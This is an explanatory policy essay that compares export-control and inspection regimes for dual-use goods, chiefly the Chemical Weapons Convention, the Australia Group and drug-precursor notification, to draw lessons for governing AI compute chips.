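# Controlling dual-use goods: what chemicals, machine tools, computers, encryption and satellites show about governing AI compute

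## What dual-use inputs are and how they differ

Dual-use goods are goods, materials, software and services that have both civilian and military uses, or both lawful and criminal ones. Phosgene is a poison gas and a raw material for plastics. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades can also cut missile parts, and a rocket that lifts a weather satellite can also lift a warhead. Governments have regulated trade in such goods for decades, usually by requiring export licences. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, is a recent addition. It comes mainly from specialised chips. In the United States, exporters of those chips apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles applications for machine tools and encryption products.

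Many dual-use goods are inputs, which buyers need to make or do something else, and this makes them hard to control. A tank has one obvious purpose, but a drum of solvent or a rack of chips has thousands, and nearly every buyer wants it for a harmless one. A good's benign share is the portion of its trade that goes to harmless uses. When that share is very high, harmful sales are so few that officials struggle to find them without stopping harmless ones.

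Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's firms make 100,000 export sales of some good in a year and that 100 of these supply weapons programmes. Officials screen every sale with a test that catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. They catch 90 bad sales and hold up 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty is right. Now suppose they can describe the dangerous grade of the good so narrowly that only 5,000 sales fit the description, including 80 of the bad ones. The same test catches 72 bad sales and holds up 246 harmless ones, so more than one flag in five is right. But nobody screens the 20 bad sales that fall outside the description.

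### The steps common to all controls

Controls on very different goods follow much the same steps. Officials define the good, require the seller to get permission or give notice, check the buyer, watch for diversion (the passing of a lawfully sold good to a forbidden user or use) and punish offenders. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires states to take most of these steps wherever trade could contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They must control export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, establish end-user controls, and enforce criminal or civil penalties. They need not agree on what to control. The World Trade Organization points out that neither the resolution nor its committee prescribes a control list (an official list of goods, defined by technical properties, that need permission to export).

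Many states take their control lists from four groups of supplier countries, which cover nuclear goods, chemical and biological goods, missiles, and conventional arms with their related technology. The fourth group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has some forty members. According to its *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), members start with goods that are major or key elements of military capability. They then consider foreign availability (whether a buyer they refuse can get an equivalent elsewhere), whether governments can control the export effectively, whether the item can be specified clearly and objectively, and whether another group already covers it. A good that matters a great deal to armies can therefore still be a poor candidate for listing.

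Export licences vary in scope. An individual licence lets one exporter supply one end-user. A global licence lets one exporter supply several buyers or countries, and in the European Union (EU) the firm must first submit an internal compliance programme. A general licence, or in American usage a licence exception, is a standing permission open to any exporter who meets published conditions. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counted 133,470 authorisations and notifications in 2024, for trade worth €77.6 billion. General authorisations made up about 85 per cent of that number, most of them under a single EU authorisation for exports to ten friendly countries. EU governments refused 487 transactions, roughly one for every 38 individual licences they granted. China was the largest destination for individual licences, at €9.6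 billion, so the need for a licence did not amount to an embargo on a rival.

Refusals are a poor measure of the benign share, since a competent smuggler either does not apply for a licence or applies under a respectable name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports in its *Annual Report to Congress* that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. Regulators usually respond with on-site checks. BIS completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, but only 54 took place before it decided on a licence.

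### Lists and end uses

Under a list-based control, an exporter of any item with the listed properties needs a licence or must qualify for an exception, however reputable the buyer. The EU list holds more than 1,800 items. Lists are useful because an exporter can tell from a data sheet whether an item is controlled, and a customs officer or a court can check the answer. But they can become outdated. The EU update that took effect in November 2024 added decisions that the supplier clubs had made during 2023, and in January 2024 the Commission proposed adding goods that had gone uncontrolled because the clubs were slow to decide.

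An end-use control applies because of a good's purpose or buyer, whether or not the good is on a list. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) required exporters to get authorisation for unlisted goods once the authorities had warned them that the goods were, or might be, meant for weapons of mass destruction. Officials call such a rule a catch-all. In 2003, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a similar rule for military end uses in countries under an arms embargo. Under that rule, a firm that is aware of such a purpose must also tell the authorities, who then decide whether the sale needs a licence.

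American law combines both methods. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, whether an item needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use. Goods labelled EAR99 are subject to the rules but are not on the control list, so most can be exported without a licence unless the buyer, the purpose or an embargo triggers a control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) contains separate end-use controls for supercomputers, advanced chips and the equipment that makes them.

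End-use controls depend on knowing the buyer. Exporters who ask few questions learn little, and intelligence agencies can warn firms only about buyers they have noticed. Lists of controlled goods work best when the dangerous version of a good differs measurably from the ordinary one. When it doesn't, officials have to rely on what they can learn about buyers.

### Distinguishability and integration

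Technologies differ greatly in how sharply anyone can separate the dangerous version from the ordinary one. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe break dual use into two dimensions. They study arms control between states, which need a way to check that rivals are complying.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

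- Physical properties: a battleship has guns and armour that a cargo vessel lacks, whereas dangerous microbes look the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory.
- Development pathway: a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.
- Doctrine and deployment: a missile in a remote silo looks unlike a space rocket on a public launch site, even if the two share an engine.
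- Speed of conversion: the longer a civilian factory takes to switch to arms, the better the chance that someone notices.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian use separately, based on how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply an additional user can adopt it.

Low distinguishability means that states need close inspection to detect cheating. High integration means that close inspection reveals too much, because an inspector who examines one widely used device also learns about everything else that depends on it. Four predictions follow. Technology that is distinguishable and has few uses should be the easiest to limit by agreement. If it is distinguishable but widely used, states should rely on their own intelligence or on tightly limited inspections. If it is indistinguishable but has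 few uses, they should accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. Technology that is both indistinguishable and widely integrated falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", in which any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too many secrets.

They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. Some changed character over time, so they make up 29 episodes. Two were distinguishable and niche, and both produced agreements. Sixteen were distinguishable and widely integrated, and many of these produced limits with light or restricted monitoring. Six were indistinguishable and niche, and three of these produced agreements. The other five, in the dead zone, were indistinguishable and widely integrated (cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970). The only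 significant agreement on them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Nuclear technology's niche role helped make a treaty with inspections possible. Bomb and power programmes share plants, materials and most of their development path, so a treaty without inspections would have achieved little. States accepted inspectors under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty because visiting an enrichment plant reveals almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider military concerns.

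Widespread civilian use does not by itself put a technology beyond inspection. Chemical technology is used throughout civilian industry, while armies confined poison gas to specialised units with narrow missions. Governments agreed to intrusive inspections in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention once they had found ways to protect trade secrets and unrelated military sites.

Space technology moved from one cell to another. Early satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell what they were for, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without a verification clause. During the 1970s satellites spread into ordinary military and commercial work, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration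 said that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that the inspections that might help would disclose too much, which are the two reasons the theory predicts.

The test is open to criticism because Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves, the most favourable cell holds two episodes, and they count even the Biological Weapons Convention as support. The cases that moved between cells are more persuasive, because the technology changed while the negotiating governments stayed the same. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to freeze ballistic missiles in 1964, when their space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. They succeeded in the 1970s, after they had moved the missiles into silos. In June 1979 they signed a second treaty on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress.

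Vaynman and Volpe's dataset covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It excludes components such as microprocessors, support functions such as communications and cryptology, and the means of production. For the control of inputs, these exclusions matter more than what the dataset includes. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe score twelve of the excluded technologies as illustrations. They rate all twelve as highly integrated and ten as indistinguishable, among them semiconductors, high-performance computers and industrial manufacturing. They write that no international agreements limit these technologies, and that including them would have made the theory look better supported, because states had little to gain from mutual restraint in these areas.

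A historical case in the appendix suggests what inspecting the means of production involves. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors into Germany, where many of some 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors were told to separate general machinery from machinery made for war, but found that much of it could serve either purpose. The firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. The Allies left most of the machine tools in place and had to keep returning, often unannounced. Germany, as a defeated country, could not refuse them.

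The statement that no agreements cover these technologies needs a qualification. Vaynman and Volpe count supplier clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group as arms control, because each member gives up sales. The EU control list, which follows the decisions of such clubs, includes machine tools, chip-making equipment and encryption. States have thus agreed many times to withhold indistinguishable, widely integrated inputs from third parties, but they have not agreed to limit their own holdings. A mutual limit requires each state to open its factories to rivals, while an export control requires it only to police its own sellers. The dead zone is therefore strong evidence against an inspected treaty on such goods and much weaker evidence against licensing.

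Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about controlling AI because they expect its military uses to be hidden in source code that no state will show to a rival. They suggest that governments regulate conduct instead of capability. Their argument concerns AI systems rather than the chips that run them, which are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and ship.

### Seven goods compared

Whether a good is a physical object matters as much as its uses. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) set out seven considerations for judging a control. Three of them apply readily to older goods. If a technology is almost entirely software, they expect attempts to deny access to fail. The more widely a technology has spread, the more parties must join for a control to work. And when it has a large civilian market,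 it is harder to stop adversaries from buying it openly without cutting firms' profits and tempting some firms into illicit sales.

The table lists those traits alongside distinguishability. The entries on benign share and suppliers are rough judgements. Vaynman and Volpe scored the distinguishability of chemicals, computers and satellites directly. Their scores for industrial manufacturing and semiconductors cover machine tools and AI chips. They did not score drug precursors (chemicals that illicit laboratories use to make drugs) or encryption.

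| Good | Benign share | Form | Suppliers | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemicals | Nearly all | Physical, used up | Thousands of plants | Low; civilian plants convert quickly |
| Drug precursors | Nearly all, for most substances | Physical, used up | Many traders, fewer makers | Low; medicines and illicit drugs can start from the same substance |
| Machine tools | Nearly all | Physical, lasts for years | Many, but few for the most precise | Low; one machine cuts both kinds of part |
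| Computers | Nearly all | Physical, lasts for years | Few at first, many later | Low |
| Encryption | Nearly all | Copyable | Anyone who can write or download software | Low |
| Satellites | Most, though armed forces are large customers | Physical; the images are copyable | Few makers | High until about 1970, low since |
| AI chips | Nearly all | Physical, lasts for years; trained models are copyable | A handful of designers, fewer advanced factories | Low |

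Two of the columns hardly vary, because most buyers of every good are harmless and an observer can seldom tell harmless uses from harmful ones by looking. These traits can't explain why controls on some of the goods held up better than controls on others. The goods do differ in their form, their number of suppliers and the politics of each case. They also differ in durability. A chemical is used up in making a product, whereas a machine tool or a chip can pass to a new owner years after an honest first sale.

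Foreign availability depends on the number of suppliers. Reviewing controls during and after the Cold War, Gallagher and colleagues concluded that denial policies slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and also spurred them to develop the technology at home. Denial therefore delays a state when there are few suppliers, but prolonged denial tends to create new ones.

### What counts as workable

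A control is workable if ordinary trade continues, if officials detect diversion or make it difficult, and if suppliers keep enforcing the rules. A government can easily meet any one of these conditions by giving up on another.

The useful measures of how controls affect trade are the share of business that moves under standing permissions and the time the rest spends waiting for a licence. Marine Link reported that in fiscal 2023 BIS took 38 days on average to process an application and denied 2 per cent of 37,943. BIS says it averaged 62 days over about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, a pace it calls expeditious. The legal limit is 90 days, within which BIS has nine for a first review and other agencies have 30 to respond, as CSIS explains in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Delays also affect customers who will never be refused. Exporters of chips to allies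 such as Canada and Japan waited 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures that Transport Topics published in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Diversion is harder to measure, because the successful cases leave no record. Reported infringements in the EU rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, which could reflect more smuggling or better policing. A better measure is how much more a forbidden buyer spends than an ordinary customer, how much longer they wait, and how inferior their substitutes are. By that measure, a control that delays a weapons programme by several years has had some effect, even if the programme succeeds.

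Suppliers matter because they see orders that officials mostly do not. Under the Wassenaar guidelines, exporters who use general licences should record what they shipped, when, how much and to whom, and national authorities can withdraw permission to use these licences. Fear of punishment also encourages compliance. BIS fined the software firm Cadence Design Systems $95 million in 2025, and the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million in 2026, for sales to companies on its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers. But a firm's willingness to comply also depends on its competitors abroad. BIS reports that American controls on chip-making equipment and components still differ from those of allied countries, so some American firms refuse orders that foreign rivals may be free to fill.

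## Graded lists and inspections: the chemical weapons treaty

American makers of chip equipment can lose orders to rivals in countries with looser rules. Chemical makers seldom complain of this, because 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and accepted the same minimum rules. The treaty, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

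Members of the treaty declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of them. The continuing task is to keep civilian industry from supplying new weapons. That industry depends on many of the same ingredients, so the negotiators could not simply ban a list of substances.

### A ban on purposes

The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its intended use, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Article II covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The type and quantity must also fit the purpose. A cancer laboratory may keep a few milligrams of ricin, a plant poison, but its research could not justify a hundred kilograms.

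The criterion cannot go out of date, because it covers even poisons that nobody has yet invented. It also covers chlorine, which water companies buy by the tonne and which appears on none of the treaty's lists. But a rule this broad gives little practical guidance. A sales clerk cannot tell from an order form what a buyer intends, and inspectors cannot visit every place that holds something toxic.

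US federal prosecutors once applied the treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon to a personal dispute. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car door and letterbox of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. They charged Bond under the statute that implements the treaty, since revenge is not a permitted purpose. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction and held that the statute did not reach an ordinary local assault.

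The negotiators therefore defined the offence by the purpose rule and added lists to set what firms must report and where inspectors go.

### Three schedules and a fourth class

The lists, which the treaty calls schedules, sort chemicals by the danger they pose and the size of their civilian market. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, most of them developed as weapons. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that could contribute to weapons and have some legitimate uses but are not made commercially in large quantities. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that could contribute to weapons but that industry makes in bulk. A fourth class covers plants that make other organic chemicals in quantity, because similar equipment could make weapons, but excludes plants that produce only hydrocarbons or explosives.

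| Class | Examples | A site declares above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Any amount at the one small facility each state may run; 100 g at a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | Every declared site | Between members only, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with advance notice to OPCW and no re-export |
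| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Between members only |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Open between members; a non-member's government must certify the end use |
| Other plants | Most organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | No treaty limits |

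No state may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Britain enforces this limit by licensing every holder, and it licensed 11 organisations in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

The gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds matters most in Schedule 2. National Authority CWC, India's treaty office, describes the inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. At the end of 2024, members had declared 457 Schedule 2 sites, but only 229 were large enough for routine inspection. The rest report their activities but are not routinely inspected.

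The Schedule 2 rules also apply further down the supply chain. Firms must declare sites that make, process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals, but for Schedule 3 they declare only production sites. A firm that buys phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, to make plastics has nothing to declare, but one that buys a Schedule 2 chemical to make ink may have to declare it. The difference reflects the volume of trade. Members reported moving about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals between countries in 2023 and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, and officials can follow the smaller flow to its users at a tolerable cost.

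### Thiodiglycol from factory to export

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink and textile dyeing. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, so the treaty lists it in the part of Schedule 2 that has a declaration threshold of one tonne a year. A plant that makes 40 tonnes a year and sells five to an ink company would therefore have to declare its production.

Each autumn the plant tells its government what it expects to produce, and the government passes this to the OPCW at least 60 days before the new year. The government then has 90 days after the year ends to report what the plant actually did. The ink company declares its five tonnes as well. A customer that buys the finished ink usually declares nothing, because members have agreed to ignore mixtures that contain 30 per cent or less of such a chemical.

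Because the plant is above the ten-tonne inspection threshold, it can expect its first inspection within a year of its first declaration, according to National Authority CWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. OPCW gives 48 hours' notice, and the team may stay up to 96 hours. The inspectors compare stocks and sales records with the declaration, look for signs that material has gone missing, and check that the site holds no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The ink company is below the threshold, so OPCW does not inspect it.

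When the plant exports to another member, both governments report the trade. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires each state to report its total imports and exports of every Schedule 2 chemical for each partner country. The OPCW compares the two countries' figures, so in principle a consignment that leaves one and never reaches the other will show up as a mismatch.

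OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold in 2023, and 567 of them showed discrepancies between the exporting and importing states' declarations. Discrepancies often have innocent causes, such as a shipment leaving in December and arriving in January, or two customs services classifying the same drum differently. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) includes guidance on settling such cases. But when 70 per cent of transfers show discrepancies, a real diversion would be hard to tell from a clerical error.

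The treaty forbids sales of chemicals such as thiodiglycol to non-members, but members made exceptions for consumer goods in retail packaging and for products that contain no more than 10 per cent of such a chemical. An exporter may send pens in retail packaging to Egypt, a non-member, even if their ink contains thiodiglycol, but may not send a drum of the chemical.

### What industry asked for

Chemical firms feared that inspectors would carry trade secrets to competitors, and defence ministries had a similar worry about military sites. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of any site at short notice, but its officials later had second thoughts about what rivals might see. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s to find out how much a host could hide without defeating the purpose of the inspection. Several governments also held trial inspections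 at chemical plants.

The result was managed access, which lets a host state cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers, restrict inspectors to a sample of rooms they choose, and limit chemical tests to checking for scheduled chemicals. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. The negotiators wrote these rules for short-notice inspections that one member demands of another, and extended them to routine visits to the fourth class of plants.

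A facility agreement is a written plan for inspecting a single site. It sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read and how they take samples, so after the first visit a plant manager knows roughly what the next one will involve. Every Schedule 1 facility needs an agreement, and a Schedule 2 site needs one unless the OPCW and the host government agree that it does not. For the remaining sites, the host government decides whether it wants one.

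OPCW also has rules on what its staff may reveal. At OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy director-general called the confidentiality policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive. OPCW even protects the name of one of the eight states that declared chemical weapons, at that state's request, and the annual report still calls it "a State Party". In India, National Authority CWC also instructs the officers who escort inspectors around plants to protect the firm's confidential information.

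These protections removed firms' main reason to oppose the treaty. Firms also had reasons to support it, because they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas and they preferred one set of rules to many. The ban on trade with non-members gave them a commercial motive too. During the American debate on ratification, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the largest US producers, warned that staying out could cost the industry about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

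American drug and biotechnology companies reached the opposite conclusion about inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, because they doubted that any rules could protect their secrets. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. The two cases suggest that an industry's support for inspections depends less on its general attitude to regulation than on what inspectors would see and what firms would lose by staying out.

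### How often the inspectors come

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The table compares that total with the number of sites at the end of 2024. The last column shows the average time between visits at that pace.

| Class | Declared sites | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2025 | Average interval |
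|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 | 5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

The grading therefore determines how much scrutiny a site receives. Inspectors also spend longer at the more dangerous sites. In 2024 a Schedule 2 inspection took 18 inspector-days on average, compared with about eight for one of the other plants.

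The burden on honest firms is light. Britain had five inspections in 2025, two of them at a government laboratory, and none left unresolved issues. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero deals with about 350 organisations a year. About 250 of them handle such small quantities that their reports only contribute to national totals, and Britain collects these reports even though the treaty does not require them.

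The inspections mainly test whether declarations are accurate. In the 200 inspections in 2024, the OPCW recorded no uncertainties about compliance, found 11 cases that needed further attention and recommended in 108 that the declaration include more information. Three visits went to plants that turned out not to qualify for inspection because of mistakes on the forms. Inspectors took and analysed samples on only six visits.

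The long intervals between inspections in the fourth class are the weakest part of this arrangement. Many Schedule 3 sites run large units that make one product continuously and would be awkward to convert. The fourth class includes plants that make small batches of many different products and can switch to a new one much faster. If one of these plants made a weapon ingredient for a single year, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of being inspected in that time. However, a declared site would be an odd place for a secret programme.

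Capacity limits what OPCW can do about this. It carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 a year during the pandemic, and it plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The director-general has warned that travel costs and insecurity in several countries may keep OPCW from completing the 2026 programme. Governments can also be slow to report. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that reported on 2025 by the deadline, while 101 eventually reported on 2024.

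### The Australia Group

Export controls on chemical precursors are older than the treaty. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and UN investigators confirmed it in 1984. Western governments then discovered that their own firms had sold Iraq many of the ingredients and much of the equipment through ordinary trade. Several imposed controls, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. Australia invited the main supplier countries to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985 to align their lists, and the group has met regularly since.

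Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, shipped more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, one of the goods at issue, to Iraq during the war. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The treaty's inspections would do little to catch a similar middleman today, because a trader who neither makes nor uses a chemical has no plant for inspectors to visit. His deals appear only in national import and export totals, which often disagree.

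Export licensing covers this gap, since an official looks at each sale before the goods leave. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement without a treaty, coordinates this licensing. Its members agree on common lists by consensus, and each issues its own licences. The group now has 43 participants, including the EU itself, but not China or Russia. Its chemical list goes beyond the schedules, and it also covers equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors and valves. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving an essentially identical one within three years. In 2002 the group added a catch-all for unlisted goods.

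These controls have to work on goods that are almost always used for harmless purposes. In January 2012 British officials licensed the sale to Syria of two fluoride salts, which the buyer wanted for finishing aluminium window frames and showers. They revoked the licences that July, after the EU had tightened its sanctions and before the firm had shipped anything. The stated use was plausible and nothing on the licence form contradicted it, but the officials' view of Syria had changed.

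Iran and a number of developing countries objected that the Australia Group discriminated against states that had accepted the treaty and its inspections. The objection has some force, because the treaty promises members the fullest possible exchange of chemicals for peaceful purposes in return for openness, while the group's members reserve the right to refuse exports. The best argument for keeping that right is Syria's conduct as a member of the treaty. India was long sceptical of such supplier groups, but it joined the Australia Group in 2018.

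The controls did more to raise Iraq's costs than to stop its programme. Iraq turned to middlemen such as van Anraat and built its own plants to make precursors.

### Syria's missing declarations

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and by January 2016 OPCW had verified their destruction. But OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was complete. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and activities involving six previously undeclared agents. Between 2014 and 2024, OPCW raised 26 questions about the gaps and considered only seven resolved.

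Meanwhile Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators reported in January 2026 that they had reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

The schedules did not cause this failure, since sarin and mustard gas have been in Schedule 1 from the beginning. Syria left items out of its declaration. Routine inspections start from declarations, so they are good at catching a careless firm but poor at finding a government's secret depot. Even after inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a government research centre in Barzah in November 2018, the OPCW still lacked the technical information to close the matter six years later.

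The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but OPCW gained real access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. It now believes that more than 100 locations may have been part of the programme, and its teams had visited 20 of them by March 2026. They expected to find 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, but learned that someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. In July, the Executive Council, the member-state body that supervises OPCW, restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to Fadel Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August.

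### Agents outside the schedules

A list can also miss a weapon altogether. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had exposed the programme in the 1990s, but none of these agents was in the treaty's schedules. Some governments had preferred not to discuss them, partly for fear of spreading knowledge about them. In November 2019 members agreed to add several groups of them to Schedule 1. The change, the first expansion of the schedules since the treaty began, took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

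The new entries proved incomplete within months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments said that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had killed him. Epibatidine is not in the schedules either. The director-general replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

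His answer shows why the general purpose criterion matters. The gap in the list did not make any of these attacks lawful, and it does not stop the OPCW from analysing samples. But it meant that nobody had to declare the substance or notify a transfer before someone used it. The list's role is therefore prevention, and here it lags behind chemists who invent new substances.

The OPCW has blamed several chlorine attacks on Syrian forces, but the treaty's members have not added chlorine to the schedules. Its military use has been known since 1915, so they have left it off deliberately. Water treatment and plastics plants everywhere depend on chlorine, and requiring declarations would produce an enormous volume of paperwork about harmless purchases. A scheme that grades goods by civilian use will always control the most common dangerous goods least.

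### The inspection nobody has requested

The negotiators foresaw that a state might hide a site, so the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block the request. Inspectors arrive at short notice, secure the perimeter, and must get inside within 108 hours of reaching the country. The host may use managed access in the meantime.

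No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection, even against Syria. The accuser has to make its suspicions public and may have to reveal how its intelligence services formed them. Four and a half days is long enough for a guilty state to remove the evidence before inspectors get in, and an inspection that found nothing would clear it. A government that uses the procedure also invites a challenge in return. The United States weakened the procedure further in 1998, when Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

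The OPCW cannot act alone where governments are unwilling to act. It has received allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, but the director-general told the Council in March 2026 that he had no authority to start an inquiry there himself. Members do, however, invite the OPCW to inspect their own territory. Britain asked for help after the Salisbury poisoning, and Ukraine has received three technical visits, which confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained a riot control agent, a type of chemical the treaty bans in war. Inspectors on these visits can identify a chemical, but they have no right to cross the front line to trace who supplied it.

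## Notice before shipment: drug precursors

Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors compare countries' import and export figures after the year has ended, when it may be too late to recover a missing drum. Governments of countries that trade in drug precursors exchange similar information about each shipment before it leaves. Most of these chemicals have large legal markets. Pharmaceutical firms, for example, put pseudoephedrine in cold tablets, but traffickers also use it to make methamphetamine.

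### Article 12

The rules come from Article 12 of the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking (UN Office on Drugs and Crime [UNODC], 1988). By November 2024, 191 states had joined. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent 13-member panel in Vienna, monitors how they apply the convention.

Article 12 places chemicals in two tables. Table I holds mainly substances that go into the drug itself, such as ephedrine, while Table II holds mainly solvents and acids, such as acetone and sulphuric acid. Together they listed 51 chemicals at the end of 2024. Before recommending a chemical for either table, INCB must find that illicit laboratories use it frequently and that the resulting drug problem is serious enough for international action. It must also weigh the chemical's lawful uses and how easily lawful and illicit makers could replace it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs,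 a UN body of member governments, then decides by a two-thirds majority, and a new listing takes full effect 180 days after the UN informs governments.

Governments must monitor international trade in the chemicals in either table, make exporters label them, and seize a consignment if there is sufficient evidence that it is meant for making illicit drugs. Firms must report suspicious orders. Advance notice is required only for Table I chemicals, and only when the importing country has asked for it. The exporting country must then tell the importing country who is sending and receiving the goods, what they are, how much is being sent, when they are expected to leave and where they should arrive.

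Article 12 sets no deadline for a reply and gives the importing country no formal veto. Governments can stop a suspicious shipment through the duty to seize and through national law, which lets the exporting country refuse the export and the importing country refuse the import.

### One notice from order to shipment

Suppose a German firm has an order for 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine from a maker of cold tablets in Indonesia. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 111/2005* (2005), the firm must already hold a licence, which the authorities grant after considering the firm's competence and record. The firm then applies for permission to export this consignment, naming the importer, the final recipient, the quantity and the route.

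The German authority enters the details in PEN Online (short for pre-export notification), a web system that INCB has run since March 2006. The Indonesian authority can then check whether the buyer exists, whether it holds an import permit and whether Indonesia needs that much pseudoephedrine. To help with the last check, INCB publishes governments' estimates of their annual legitimate requirements for ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and two other chemicals.

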